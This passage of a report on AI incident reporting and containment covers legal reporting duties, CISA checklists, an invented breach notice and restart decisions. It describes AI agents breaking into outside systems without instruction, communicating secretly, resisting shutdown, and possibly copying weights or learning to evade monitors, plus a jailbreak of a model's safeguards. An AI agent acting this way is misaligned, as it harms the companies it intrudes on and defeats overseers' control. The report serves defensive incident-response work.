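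In late 2024 Australia passed a "limited use" rule to encourage companies to ask for help early. It covers information that a company voluntarily gives ASD or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident. The agencies may use the information to respond to the incident and protect others, but regulators can't use it to bring civil or regulatory action against the company. For example, if a company tells ASD that it postponed a security update, a regulator can't use that statement to fine the company.

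The rule doesn't give the company immunity, because criminal investigators may still use the information and regulators can obtain the same facts through their own powers, such as by demanding the company's maintenance records. It also doesn't protect reports that the law already requires. The rule was written for organisations hit by an incident, so a source developer can't assume it covers an admission about what its agent did to somebody else.

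#### OpenAI's duty in the Medicare case

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell the Australian government about the break-in at the Medicare portal. It wasn't responsible for the portal, so the critical infrastructure law didn't require it to report. The Privacy Act can apply to foreign companies that do business in Australia, but it requires only the organisation that held the information to give notice, and only if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent saw patient-level records. OpenAI may therefore not have missed any Australian reporting deadline, although it sent its email 83 days after the breach.

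The government's review and the parliamentary inquiry could lead to compulsory breach reporting, which OpenAI has said it would support. Shorter deadlines for Australian organisations wouldn't have helped, because Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach and so couldn't report it. The duty would have to fall on the company whose agent caused the breach, wherever that company is based.

### Japan's incident-response framework

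The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is a conceptual framework to help organisations that use AI respond to incidents. It creates no reporting duty. It defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond what the organisation or society will tolerate. This definition is much broader than the EU's four kinds of harm. The institute expects many AI incidents to look like ordinary cybersecurity incidents until someone analyses the cause.

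The framework sorts situations by whether responders can observe what the AI is doing and whether they can control it. The worst case is an AI they can neither observe nor control. A legal definition based on harm covers neither question, but an agency receiving a first call would still want both answered, because a harmless agent that nobody can stop may need attention sooner than a harmful one that is already switched off.

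### The duties compared

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days for signatories of the code | AI Office |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Covered organisation that suffers the incident | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | National cyber response team or other authority |
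| UK regulations of 2018 | Essential services and some digital providers | Significant disruption of the service | 72 hours | Regulator |
| UK bill, as introduced | The same, plus data centres, IT providers and critical suppliers | Also incidents that could have had a significant impact | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Regulator and NCSC |
| Australian critical infrastructure law | Operator of the asset | Actual or likely impact on the asset | 12 or 72 hours | ASD |

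Australia gives the clearest protection to companies that volunteer information. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but it doesn't stop the Commission from using a report against the company that filed it. According to act legal, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. Under NIS2, notifying doesn't itself increase an organisation's liability, but a company can still be liable for the security failure it reports.

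Of these laws, the AI Act applies most broadly to foreign companies. It covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, and a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. NIS2 also covers some foreign digital companies that offer services in the EU, including cloud providers. The British and Australian cyber rules apply mainly to those who run a service or asset in the country, so they don't cover a foreign developer solely because its agent attacks one.

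The code's deadlines could apply to an incident outside Europe. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. If the breach counted as a serious cyberattack under the code, OpenAI had to report it to the AI Office by August 17, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The Commission might not insist on a report, because it bases its authority over testing on effects within the EU market.

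## Writing the report and sharing technical evidence

A company seldom knows everything about an incident when it first has reason to report it. It can send a short first notice to help the recipient limit the damage, then updates as the facts change, and a final report once it has investigated the cause. OpenAI instead held back its Medicare notice until it understood more, so Services Australia received the notice at least 29 days later than it could have.

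### The first notice

A first notice should cover what happened and when, which systems are involved, whether the agent is still running, what the recipient should do now and whom to call. The cause and the responsible party can be identified later. Waiting to finish attribution before contacting others may delay the attribution itself, because other companies may hold some of the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, each company held part of the evidence that identified OpenAI's agents.

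Early notices are more likely to contain mistakes, and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. The sender can reduce this problem by marking how sure it is of each claim. "Confirmed" can mean that a reliable record supports the claim, and "likely" that the evidence suggests it is true but someone still has to check. "Unknown" is for important open questions that the recipient might otherwise assume the sender has settled.

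Here is an invented example:

> From Alder AI to the security team at Norwick Freight, with a copy to CISA. Tuesday, 14:20 UTC. TLP:AMBER.
>
> One of our AI agents entered your order database today without permission. Please cancel the password for the account "contractor-07" and keep all login and database records from 11:00 UTC on. To check that this message is genuine, call the security number on our website and ask for the duty manager. We will send an update by 18:20 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new.
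>
> - Confirmed: The agent logged in to that account at 11:42 UTC, and we stopped it at 13:05. Both times come from our network records.
> - Confirmed: The agent used an unreleased version of our model Alder 5. We had asked it to compare published shipping prices and had not given it the password.
> - Likely: It copied about 2,000 orders. We estimated this from the amount of data transferred.
> - Unknown: Where the agent found the password, and whether a web page it read contained a planted command.
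> - Unknown: Whether any of 14 similar agents also entered your systems. We paused all of them at 13:20.

Alder doesn't call the impact "minimal", because it hasn't seen what happened on Norwick's side. It also calls the event an intrusion rather than a "security vulnerability", the term used in OpenAI's Medicare email.

### Updates and the final report

An update should start with what has changed. If Norwick's records show that the agent copied 2,310 orders, Alder should give the new figure, say that it replaces the estimate of 2,000, and mark it as confirmed. If Alder finds that another agent tried the same password at a different company, that company needs its own first notice immediately. Numbering the updates and giving all times in UTC prevents the kind of confusion that arose over the date of the Medicare breach.

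The final report should contain a full timeline, the best explanation of the agent's behaviour, the list of affected parties, the fixes and any remaining risk. Much of this will already be in the after-action report that the Key Practices recommend. The explanation may remain uncertain, because AI incidents are hard to reproduce. A developer that reruns the task without seeing the behaviour again should report how many times it tried and what happened, since failing to reproduce the incident doesn't prove that the problem is gone.

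### The JCDC Playbook

The playbook that CISA tested in its 2024 exercises gives companies a checklist for these reports. CISA published it on January 14, 2025. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists took part in the exercises, which Microsoft and Scale AI hosted. The playbook is voluntary and mainly for members of JCDC, but other organisations can also email information to JCDC.

In the fact sheet for CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a single checklist covers both incidents and vulnerabilities:

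| Heading | Examples of what CISA wants to know |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempted attack, suspicious activity or a vulnerability; where the information came from; how certain it is |
| First detection | How the attacker got in; IP addresses, domains and file fingerprints; times |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Known flaws that attackers are using; other flaws of critical concern |
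| Affected AI | Model name, version, task and source; agent platforms; connected software |
| Affected users or victims | Sector, location and number; information lost; severity of harm; outside systems the model could reach |
| Broader impacts | Spread through the network; effects on suppliers and critical infrastructure |
| Mitigations | What the company has done, such as returning to an earlier version of a model |
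| Attribution | Suspected attacker; techniques and tools; attempts to hide traces |
| Technical data | The hostile prompt and the model's response; similarities to known malware |

CISA asks partners to share information "early and often", because the causes of AI security problems are hard to identify. It accepts reports that leave some of the points blank, so it would accept Alder's notice even with its unknowns. Members who use CISA's web form instead of email should also email their JCDC representative.

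CISA triages each report, analyses it and adds information from other sources. It also combines and checks reports, and anonymises them. It may then pass the information to companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, within the limits of the sender's TLP label. CISA may also look for other victims and notify them, share ways of detecting the attack, help disrupt the attacker's infrastructure, offer services to those affected or publish a warning. It doesn't promise any of these actions in a particular case, and it gives no response times.

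### CISA's revised form

The web form that CISA introduced on November 9, 2026 covers cyber incidents generally. CISA asks companies what kind of event they faced, with options including malware, deception of staff, "hacking techniques" and "insider threat", according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. For the activity itself, CISA uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. For example, logging in with a stolen password falls under "Valid Accounts" in ATT&CK. If two companies use that term, CISA can match their reports even if one would otherwise have written "password theft" and the other "suspicious login".

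CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. A company can submit one without signing in, but signing in lets it save a draft, track the report and follow up with CISA. For a first notice about an agent that is still running, a phone call is quicker, and the company can file the form afterwards. CISA still accepts reports by email. To send malicious code, the company first submits the incident report, then sends the file through a separate form, using the incident number to link it to the report.

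CISA did not say whether companies would use this form under the pending CIRCIA rule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Developers therefore shouldn't build their whole reporting process around it.

### What is missing for a control incident

CISA designed both the checklist and the form for cybersecurity incidents. The playbook excludes "AI safety topics", by which CISA means risks to life, health, property or the environment. In his slides for the May workshop, Nelson linked the playbook's working definition of an AI incident to cases where the AI is the victim or target. Norwick's experience fits an ordinary break-in report, but Alder's fits poorly.

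Anthropic and Microsoft raised a similar problem with NIST. Both argued that the definitions in federal information security law and SP 800-61 don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Alder had authorised its agent to run, and no intruder had taken it over.

Several facts about the agent have no proper place on the JCDC checklist:

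| Fact | Closest item on the checklist | What the developer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Task given to the agent | "Model task", apparently the model's general function | The exact instructions and limits |
| Action log | Times and technical traces of an attack | Every relevant action in order, including those that controls blocked |
| Stated reasoning | None | Relevant passages, next to the actions they accompanied |
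| Model version | Model name and version | The exact training checkpoint, and any safeguards the developer had switched off |
| Similar agents still running | Agent platforms in use | How many there are, where they run and what access they share |
| Whether anybody instructed the action | The hostile prompt, if there was one | Where the developer has looked for planted commands and what it found |

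The questions CISA announced for the revised form don't fill these gaps, since they concern the method of attack. Alder could report the use of "Valid Accounts", but that term would also describe a criminal using the same password. Alder would also have to choose an incident type. "Hacking techniques" fits what happened to Norwick, while "insider threat" might suit an agent that abuses access its own developer gave it. If companies choose differently, CISA will find it harder to connect reports about the same agent. A developer can include the missing facts in an email and quote the incident number from the form.

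The agent's stated reasoning needs more caution than the other facts. It may explain why an agent tried a password, but the account can be wrong. TechRadar's contributor advises companies to treat it as a claim and rely on logs created by the system the agent entered. The Key Practices also recommend that humans verify key facts. Alder should therefore quote the reasoning as evidence of what the model wrote, and ask Norwick for records to check what the model did.

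The same contributor complains that the monitoring practice leaves out the identity layer, meaning the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. According to ExecutiveGov, the Key Practices do refer to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. The complaint is still useful for anyone writing a notice, because Norwick can search its records for "contractor-07" much more easily than for "an agent running Alder 5".

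Common reporting formats may eventually solve some of these problems, and participants in NIST's May workshop asked for them, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST plans to examine what information AI incident reports need and may update its guidance on log management to cover AI evidence, MeriTalk reported.

### Who receives which report

The reporting stage of the Key Practices has three parts, which National Law Review summarises.

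Under Practice 8, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems were only a step on the way to another target. If Alder's agent had reached Norwick through a cloud company's server, Alder would be expected to notify the cloud company too. Developers should also give timelines and transcripts to the affected parties' responders, and share lessons with others in the supply chain, such as companies that run evaluations or provide computing infrastructure.

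Practice 9 covers reporting to government. Legally required reports come first, followed by voluntary reports to CAISSI and NSA. The voluntary reports should explain the unauthorized actions as well as the damage to systems, so most of the facts missing from CISA's checklist fit there. They should also include near-misses.

Developers that file the required report before contacting CAISSI could get expert help very late if they use all 15 days that California allows for most reports of critical safety incidents. They can avoid this delay by filing early. If a near-miss triggers no legal duty to report, they can take it to CAISSI immediately.

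In Practice 10, the agencies want developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. National Law Review summarizes the practice as publishing "when and where required", which sounds much narrower. Under the agencies' wording, having no legal duty to publish isn't a sufficient reason for silence. It is reasonable to publish after affected parties have had a chance to protect themselves, and to leave out the names of those who object.

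National Law Review describes reporting as happening throughout an incident, not just at the end. Alder should therefore tell Norwick about an incident while still investigating it, rather than waiting until the recovery work in Practice 7 is finished.

### Choosing a TLP label

Alder marked its notice TLP:AMBER. Under the current version of the protocol, this lets recipients share the notice within their organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves. TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation, and TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, such as security teams at other companies, but not in public.

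The most restrictive label can defeat the purpose of a report. If Alder marked everything TLP:RED, the person at Norwick who read the notice couldn't forward it to the engineers who control the database, and CISA couldn't use it to warn others. Alder would do better to split the material, with the full transcript under TLP:RED, the notice under TLP:AMBER and a list of suspicious addresses under TLP:GREEN. The FBI used TLP:CLEAR for its November 13 warning about the attack tool ARTEX because it wanted to reach as many organisations as possible, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

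### Removing user data

CISA asks companies to include personal information only when people need it to understand the incident. A developer should replace each name in the agent's log with a code, such as "User A", and use the same code throughout. Deleting every name and email address would be simpler, but then a reader couldn't tell whether ten actions involved one account or ten. The developer should also keep the original log unchanged, with access limited to a few investigators, in case somebody later questions the edited copy.

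A report usually doesn't need to include full passwords or access keys, because an account name or the last few characters of a key is enough for the owner to know which one to cancel. If one transcript covers several victims, each should get only the part about its own systems.

Editors can remove too much. For example, a user's prompt may contain private details but also be the only evidence of whether someone instructed the agent to act. In that case, the developer should keep the instruction, cut the private details and mark each cut.

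### Reporting flaws that the agent found

An AI agent that breaks into a company may have found a flaw in software that thousands of other companies use. Attackers could use a detailed incident report to repeat the break-in before those companies have a fix.

The developer should report the flaw separately and privately to whoever maintains the software. OpenAI did this in July when it told JFrog about the flaw its agents had used. CISA asks companies to send it unpublished attack methods through its vulnerability reporting page rather than the ordinary JCDC checklist. The incident report can refer to the flaw by tracking number and leave out the steps for exploiting it.

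Affected parties still need enough information to protect themselves. Before a fix is available, the developer can tell them which feature to switch off or which connection to block. Once there is a fix, the software's supplier should tell the public. According to Help Net Security, CISA and its allies advised suppliers in their July guidance against silent fixes and blanket confidentiality agreements. They also recommended giving each flaw a number in the public CVE catalogue, even if the supplier found it internally.

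If the flaw is in something only the victim uses, such as a custom website, the victim is also the maintainer and can receive both reports. The report of the flaw can go to the victim's vulnerability inbox, but the report that an agent has already exploited it should go to the incident response team.

### What companies get back

Companies have more reason to report if they get useful warnings in return. *One report, many missions*, an SC Media opinion article about CIRCIA, argues that the value of reporting depends on what CISA does with the reports. One company may see strange logins, another malware and a third a failed service, and only an agency with all three reports can recognise them as a single campaign.

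CISA's alert of November 30, 2026 is a recent example of such a warning. It concerns "agentic offensive frameworks" such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, which use language models to automate parts of a cyberattack. CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations (quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026). These incidents are misuse because people direct the tools.

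CISA believes the frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but don't change their techniques or the flaws they target. It therefore recommends familiar defenses: exposing fewer systems to the internet, fixing dangerous flaws first, limiting each account's permissions and dividing up networks. It also recommends keeping logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform and watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Companies should decide in advance who is authorized to contain an attack.

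The alert gives companies a reason to act but is less useful for judging the threat. MeriTalk reported that CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies were affected. It is also unclear how much CISA learned from voluntary reports, since federal civilian agencies must report incidents and CISA's own responders see incidents directly.

The FBI's warning about ARTEX, 17 days earlier, was more specific. Attackers had used the tool since at least August, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI described attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 people. It also named the outside models that ARTEX can use, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, so model providers can look for ARTEX activity in their own accounts. In return, it asked companies for evidence about ARTEX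 campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

A general alert issued months after the first attacks can't help a company during a three-hour intrusion. Companies that need a faster answer should ask a specific question in their first notice. Alder, for example, could ask CISA whether anyone else has reported logins from the addresses its agents used.

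## Agreeing on containment and restart

In the invented case of Alder AI and Norwick Freight, Alder could stop the agent that had entered Norwick's order database, but only Norwick could cancel the password the agent had used. If the agent had also started a program on a rented server, Alder would have needed the cloud provider to freeze it. The FBI might have known from another case that criminals were selling the same password, a fact neither company could have found in its own logs.

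Containment alignment means that the developer, the affected parties and the agencies agree on what to stop and in what order, what evidence to keep, and who approves a restart. Without this agreement, one party can take a sensible step that undoes another's. For example, Norwick might wipe its database server before anyone has checked whether a second agent got in, or Alder might resume testing while the stolen password still works.

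In its 2024 draft of the national response plan, CISA notes that nobody has a complete view of a major incident. The lead agencies decide together when to act and when the response is over, or leave this to any joint coordination group they have formed. A White House group settles disputes that the coordination group can't resolve. None of this binds a private company, so a developer and the affected parties still have to reach their own agreement.

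### The decisions in order

The steps below overlap in practice, and copying evidence has to begin alongside the first one.

| Decision | Who can act | Whom to tell first | Cost of acting too early | Cost of acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and pause similar ones | Developer | Nobody; tell affected parties immediately afterwards | Half-finished actions; lost evidence | More victims |
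| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Owners of other services that use them | Legitimate services fail | The agent, or a copy, gets back in |
| Isolate affected systems | Their owner, or the cloud provider | People who depend on them | An unnecessary outage | The damage spreads |
| Preserve evidence | Each party, for its own records | Anyone about to delete or rebuild something | Little, apart from storage and staff time | The records are gone |
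| Search for what the agent left behind | Each owner, in its own systems | Developer, which can list the agent's actions | A false all-clear | A hidden route stays open |
| Rebuild | Owner of the system | Investigators who still need the old one | Lost evidence, or a rebuilt flaw | A longer outage |
| Approve a restart | Developer's leadership for the agent; each owner for its own systems | Affected parties and the agencies involved | The incident happens again | Lost work; users go without the service |

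Practices 5 and 6 of the Key Practices cover the response, and Practice 7 covers the recovery.

### Stopping the agent and others like it

NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents and check whether those agents took part or could fail in the same way, according to National Law Review. Developers should write their shutdown policies in advance. These policies should also apply when a monitor fails or has been tampered with, The Vanguard USA reports. That can mean stopping agents that have done nothing wrong, because the developer can't tell whether an agent is misbehaving without a working monitor.

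A written policy also takes pressure off whoever is on call. A rule to pause any agent that probes the company's network would have interrupted the test that OpenAI's on-call staff let continue on June 27, though not necessarily the later tests. It would also have interrupted some harmless work.

The developer should decide beforehand what counts as a "similar" agent. Pausing only agents on the same task may miss others that share a password, while pausing every agent running the same model may halt the work of thousands of customers. A reasonable starting rule is to immediately pause agents that share credentials or a test environment, and to pause the others running the same model once the evidence points to the model as the cause.

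An agent told to stop may carry on if its tools still work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that the harness, the software connecting a model to files, accounts and tools, determines what the agent can do. The article recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation checks that an agent has lost all access and is no longer doing anything. The drills should involve groups of agents, because in July OpenAI's agents communicated with each other when they were supposed to work separately.

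### Closing access and searching for leftovers

Isolating one machine may not stop an agent, so participants in NIST's workshop discussed containment based on permissions, as ExecutiveGov reported. Responders would revoke all the agent's permissions, wherever it is running. This is easier if each agent has its own short-lived credential, as TechRadar's contributor recommends. If Norwick's overnight billing program shared the agent's "contractor-07" account, for example, cancelling the account would stop the billing as well as the agent.

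Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, described this problem at the workshop in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026). He said that AI systems create service accounts and access keys that never appear in responders' inventories, so responders can't tell which part of the business will fail when they revoke one. He warned that a badly planned containment step can do more damage than the attacker. For example, killing an agent can leave corrupted data in other systems, and returning to an earlier model can break services built on the newer one. Saul's slides include no figures on how often this happens, but it takes little effort to follow his recommendation and list, for each AI system, the ways to contain it, the harm each would do to the business and who may accept that harm.

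The developer and the owners of the affected systems both need to help search for anything the agent left behind. The developer knows what its agent did but usually can't look inside their networks. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to remove backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. They are particularly concerned about ways for an agent to copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. Either could let the activity continue after the developer has shut down the original agent.

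Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already sent out. In the PyPI incident, the malicious package could still do harm after the test ended. The library's operator had to remove the package to prevent new installations, and the owners of the 15 systems that had already installed it had to clean those systems separately.

### Rebuilding and approving a restart

Under Practice 7, a developer should rebuild from verified versions of the model weights, harness, tool settings and container images (the packaged software environments in which agents run). It should fix the flaws the agent exploited or report them to someone who can fix them. Before restarting, it should test that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.

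The developer should also check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. This works even if nobody can reproduce the incident, because the model doesn't have to misbehave again. But a successful replay shows only that the controls catch those actions. An agent that is blocked may try something else, so the developer should test variations too.

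An incident during training needs extra care, because the model may learn from it. Suppose an agent breaks into a server, finds the answers to its test and gets a high score. Training on that score would reward the break-in, but penalising only the break-ins that the developer's monitor caught may teach the model to avoid the monitor. The agencies propose "training-safe recovery", a recovery designed so that it neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. One cautious option is to return to a checkpoint from before the incident and leave the affected runs out of the training data.

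Senior leaders should restart the work only if they accept the remaining risk, and the company should record the decision and the risk. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the agencies want executives more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, after staff have told them about the risks.

But executives would be accepting a risk that falls partly on other people. Norwick has a stronger interest than Alder in knowing that the same thing won't happen again. If every affected party had a veto, one company could block a restart indefinitely, perhaps to gain an advantage in a dispute over compensation. Alder could instead send Norwick and CAISSI its test results a day before restarting and answer any objections in writing. That would delay Alder by a day but give others a chance to spot a mistake.

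### Stopping at once or preserving evidence

A responder who switches off a machine loses whatever was in its memory, which may include the agent's unfinished actions or the password it was using. The responder can copy the memory first, but the agent may break into another company while the machine is still running.

The developer can often avoid this choice by cutting the agent's network connection, then freezing the machine instead of switching it off. The agent can then no longer reach outsiders, and investigators can copy the machine's memory later. If freezing isn't possible and the agent is harming someone, the developer should stop it and accept the loss of evidence. If the agent is in a closed laboratory and its logs are on a separate system, taking a few minutes to copy the memory before stopping it is easier to justify.

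Some of the agencies' own advice makes evidence harder to keep. In Practice 1, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which a developer discards after each run so that agents can't leave anything for one another. In Practice 5, they ask the developer to preserve environments, intermediate checkpoints and logs, including the actions that controls rejected, as far as needed for an investigation. To follow both practices, the developer needs an automatic rule that suspends deletion once somebody suspects an incident.

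The affected party faces the same problem. Norwick will want to reinstall its database server quickly, but it should first copy the disk and tell Alder which records it has kept.

### Watching the intruder or closing access

Investigators sometimes want to leave an intruder's access open for a while to try to learn who is behind the attack, find other victims or locate the attacker's servers. If one victim closes access too soon, the attacker may notice and move elsewhere. But the victim risks losing more data while access stays open, and usually wants the intruder out.

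This argument for waiting is strongest when people are directing the attack, as in the GTG-1002 case. It is weak in a control incident, because there is no hidden attacker to identify and the developer already has the agent's records. The developer should stop the agent, and the victim should close its access. If nobody knows yet who developed the agent, watching the agent might help identify the developer, but asking the large developers directly is safer.

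The FBI can ask Norwick to keep an account open, but Norwick leads its own response and can refuse. If it agrees, both sides should set a time limit and decide what will end the operation early, such as the intruder starting to copy customer data. Norwick should also ask who would pay if the delay makes things worse. If there are several victims, they can close access at the same time so that the intruder has less warning.

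### Shutting down a service that hospitals or utilities need

Suppose a hospital uses Alder 5 to sort scans by urgency, and the model's developer, Alder, discovers that agents running the same model have been breaking into other companies. Shutting down the model would protect those companies but could delay a patient's diagnosis. Alder can make the decision, but it may not know how the hospital uses the model.

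Alder has options between full service and a complete shutdown. It could remove the model's ability to use tools but let it keep reading scans, or it could keep the service running only for named hospitals. It could also give the hospital half an hour to switch to manual sorting. But if the agent is changing records inside the hospital, Alder should stop it immediately, because the hospital already can't rely on the service.

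Hospitals and utilities can prepare for this. In May 2026, CISA launched the CI Fortify programme to help critical infrastructure operators keep a "minimum viable set of operations" running during a cyber incident. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that operators should prepare to work without the internet, phones, cloud services or outside suppliers. "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work," said Matthew Rogers, an industrial control expert at CISA. Operators should also examine their dependence on suppliers before a crisis. For the hospital, this means asking Alder how much warning to expect and practising a morning without the model.

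### What governments can compel

Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, can respond to a serious threat by issuing an emergency directive that orders a federal civilian agency to take "any lawful action" with its information systems. This includes systems that a contractor runs for the agency, but not military, intelligence or other national security systems. In December 2020, for example, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network management product that attackers had compromised. CISA could similarly order agencies to disconnect an AI service, but the developer could keep running the model for everyone else.

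The FBI can act on privately owned computers if a judge approves. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge issue one warrant to search damaged computers remotely in five or more judicial districts, if the FBI is investigating certain hacking crimes. In 2021 the FBI used a court-approved operation to remove hostile programs from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States without asking the owners, but the operation didn't fix the flaw that had let the attackers in. This power might help clean up after a malicious package spreads, but the hacking crimes named in the rule require a person to have acted intentionally, which prosecutors may struggle to show when an AI agent acts without instructions.

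The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. That could describe a foreign group misusing a model, but it is a poor fit for an American company's agent that gets out of control in an American data centre. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions IEEPA among several laws that may be relevant to AI, depending on how the government approaches the technology. The Commerce Department relied on export control law instead when it restricted Fable 5.

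Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider reduce a model's risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. Before requesting risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. This procedure gives both sides time to agree on a remedy, but it is too slow to stop an agent during an attack.

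### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos model that the company had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

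The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter. Reddie says that an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

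Others described the episode differently. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that the bypass gave access to much more dangerous abilities, including writing working attack code. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and considered it defensive research. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, a concern Anthropic said the government had never raised. Without an official explanation, outsiders can't judge whether the order was proportionate.

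Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick said the decision to lift them followed coordination with Anthropic and others in government, GovConWire reported.

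Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that the order fits export control law. They write that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Now that Commerce has lifted the controls, the court may never decide these questions.

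The restart is also a weak precedent. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", which doesn't specify a test that other developers could meet. Hoefer warns that individual decisions like this can build up into a set of rules before any public debate.

A company that can restrict a model by country, customer or feature may be able to comply with a narrow order without cutting off all its users. Anthropic couldn't do this quickly enough when it received an order aimed at foreigners, so organisations that defend American infrastructure also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

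An export order would have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They were running on OpenAI's own systems, and a licence requirement for foreign users doesn't stop a company from running its own tests.

### Who decided on pauses and restarts

In June 2026, Anthropic chose to disable its models for everyone, but it needed the Commerce Department's permission to give foreigners access again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit the first users of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed to the request.

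OpenAI made its own decisions about the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, including the decision to resume them on July 7, two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service. No agency is known to have learned of the problem in time to object to the restart.

OpenAI's responders had missed that the agents still had a way to communicate. An outside reviewer could have asked about this, though that might not have prevented the restart. OpenAI has since promised automatic pauses, which would not need anyone's decision, but the company still has to decide who may approve a restart.

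## Legal risks that discourage sharing

In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described early warning signs and its decisions to continue testing. Other developers can learn from that account, but a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer can also use it to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and kept testing anyway.

A source developer that reports an incident has to describe its own conduct, whereas the victim of a break-in mostly describes what somebody else did. Agencies will want to know which safeguards were off, who had approved that and what earlier warnings staff had seen. The answers could be the best evidence that the developer broke the law.

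### Hacking law when nobody gave the order

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. If OpenAI's employees had done what its agents did, they would probably have committed that crime. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like an indictment with a confession.

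But nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time about the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't pursue a CFAA charge under the current law.

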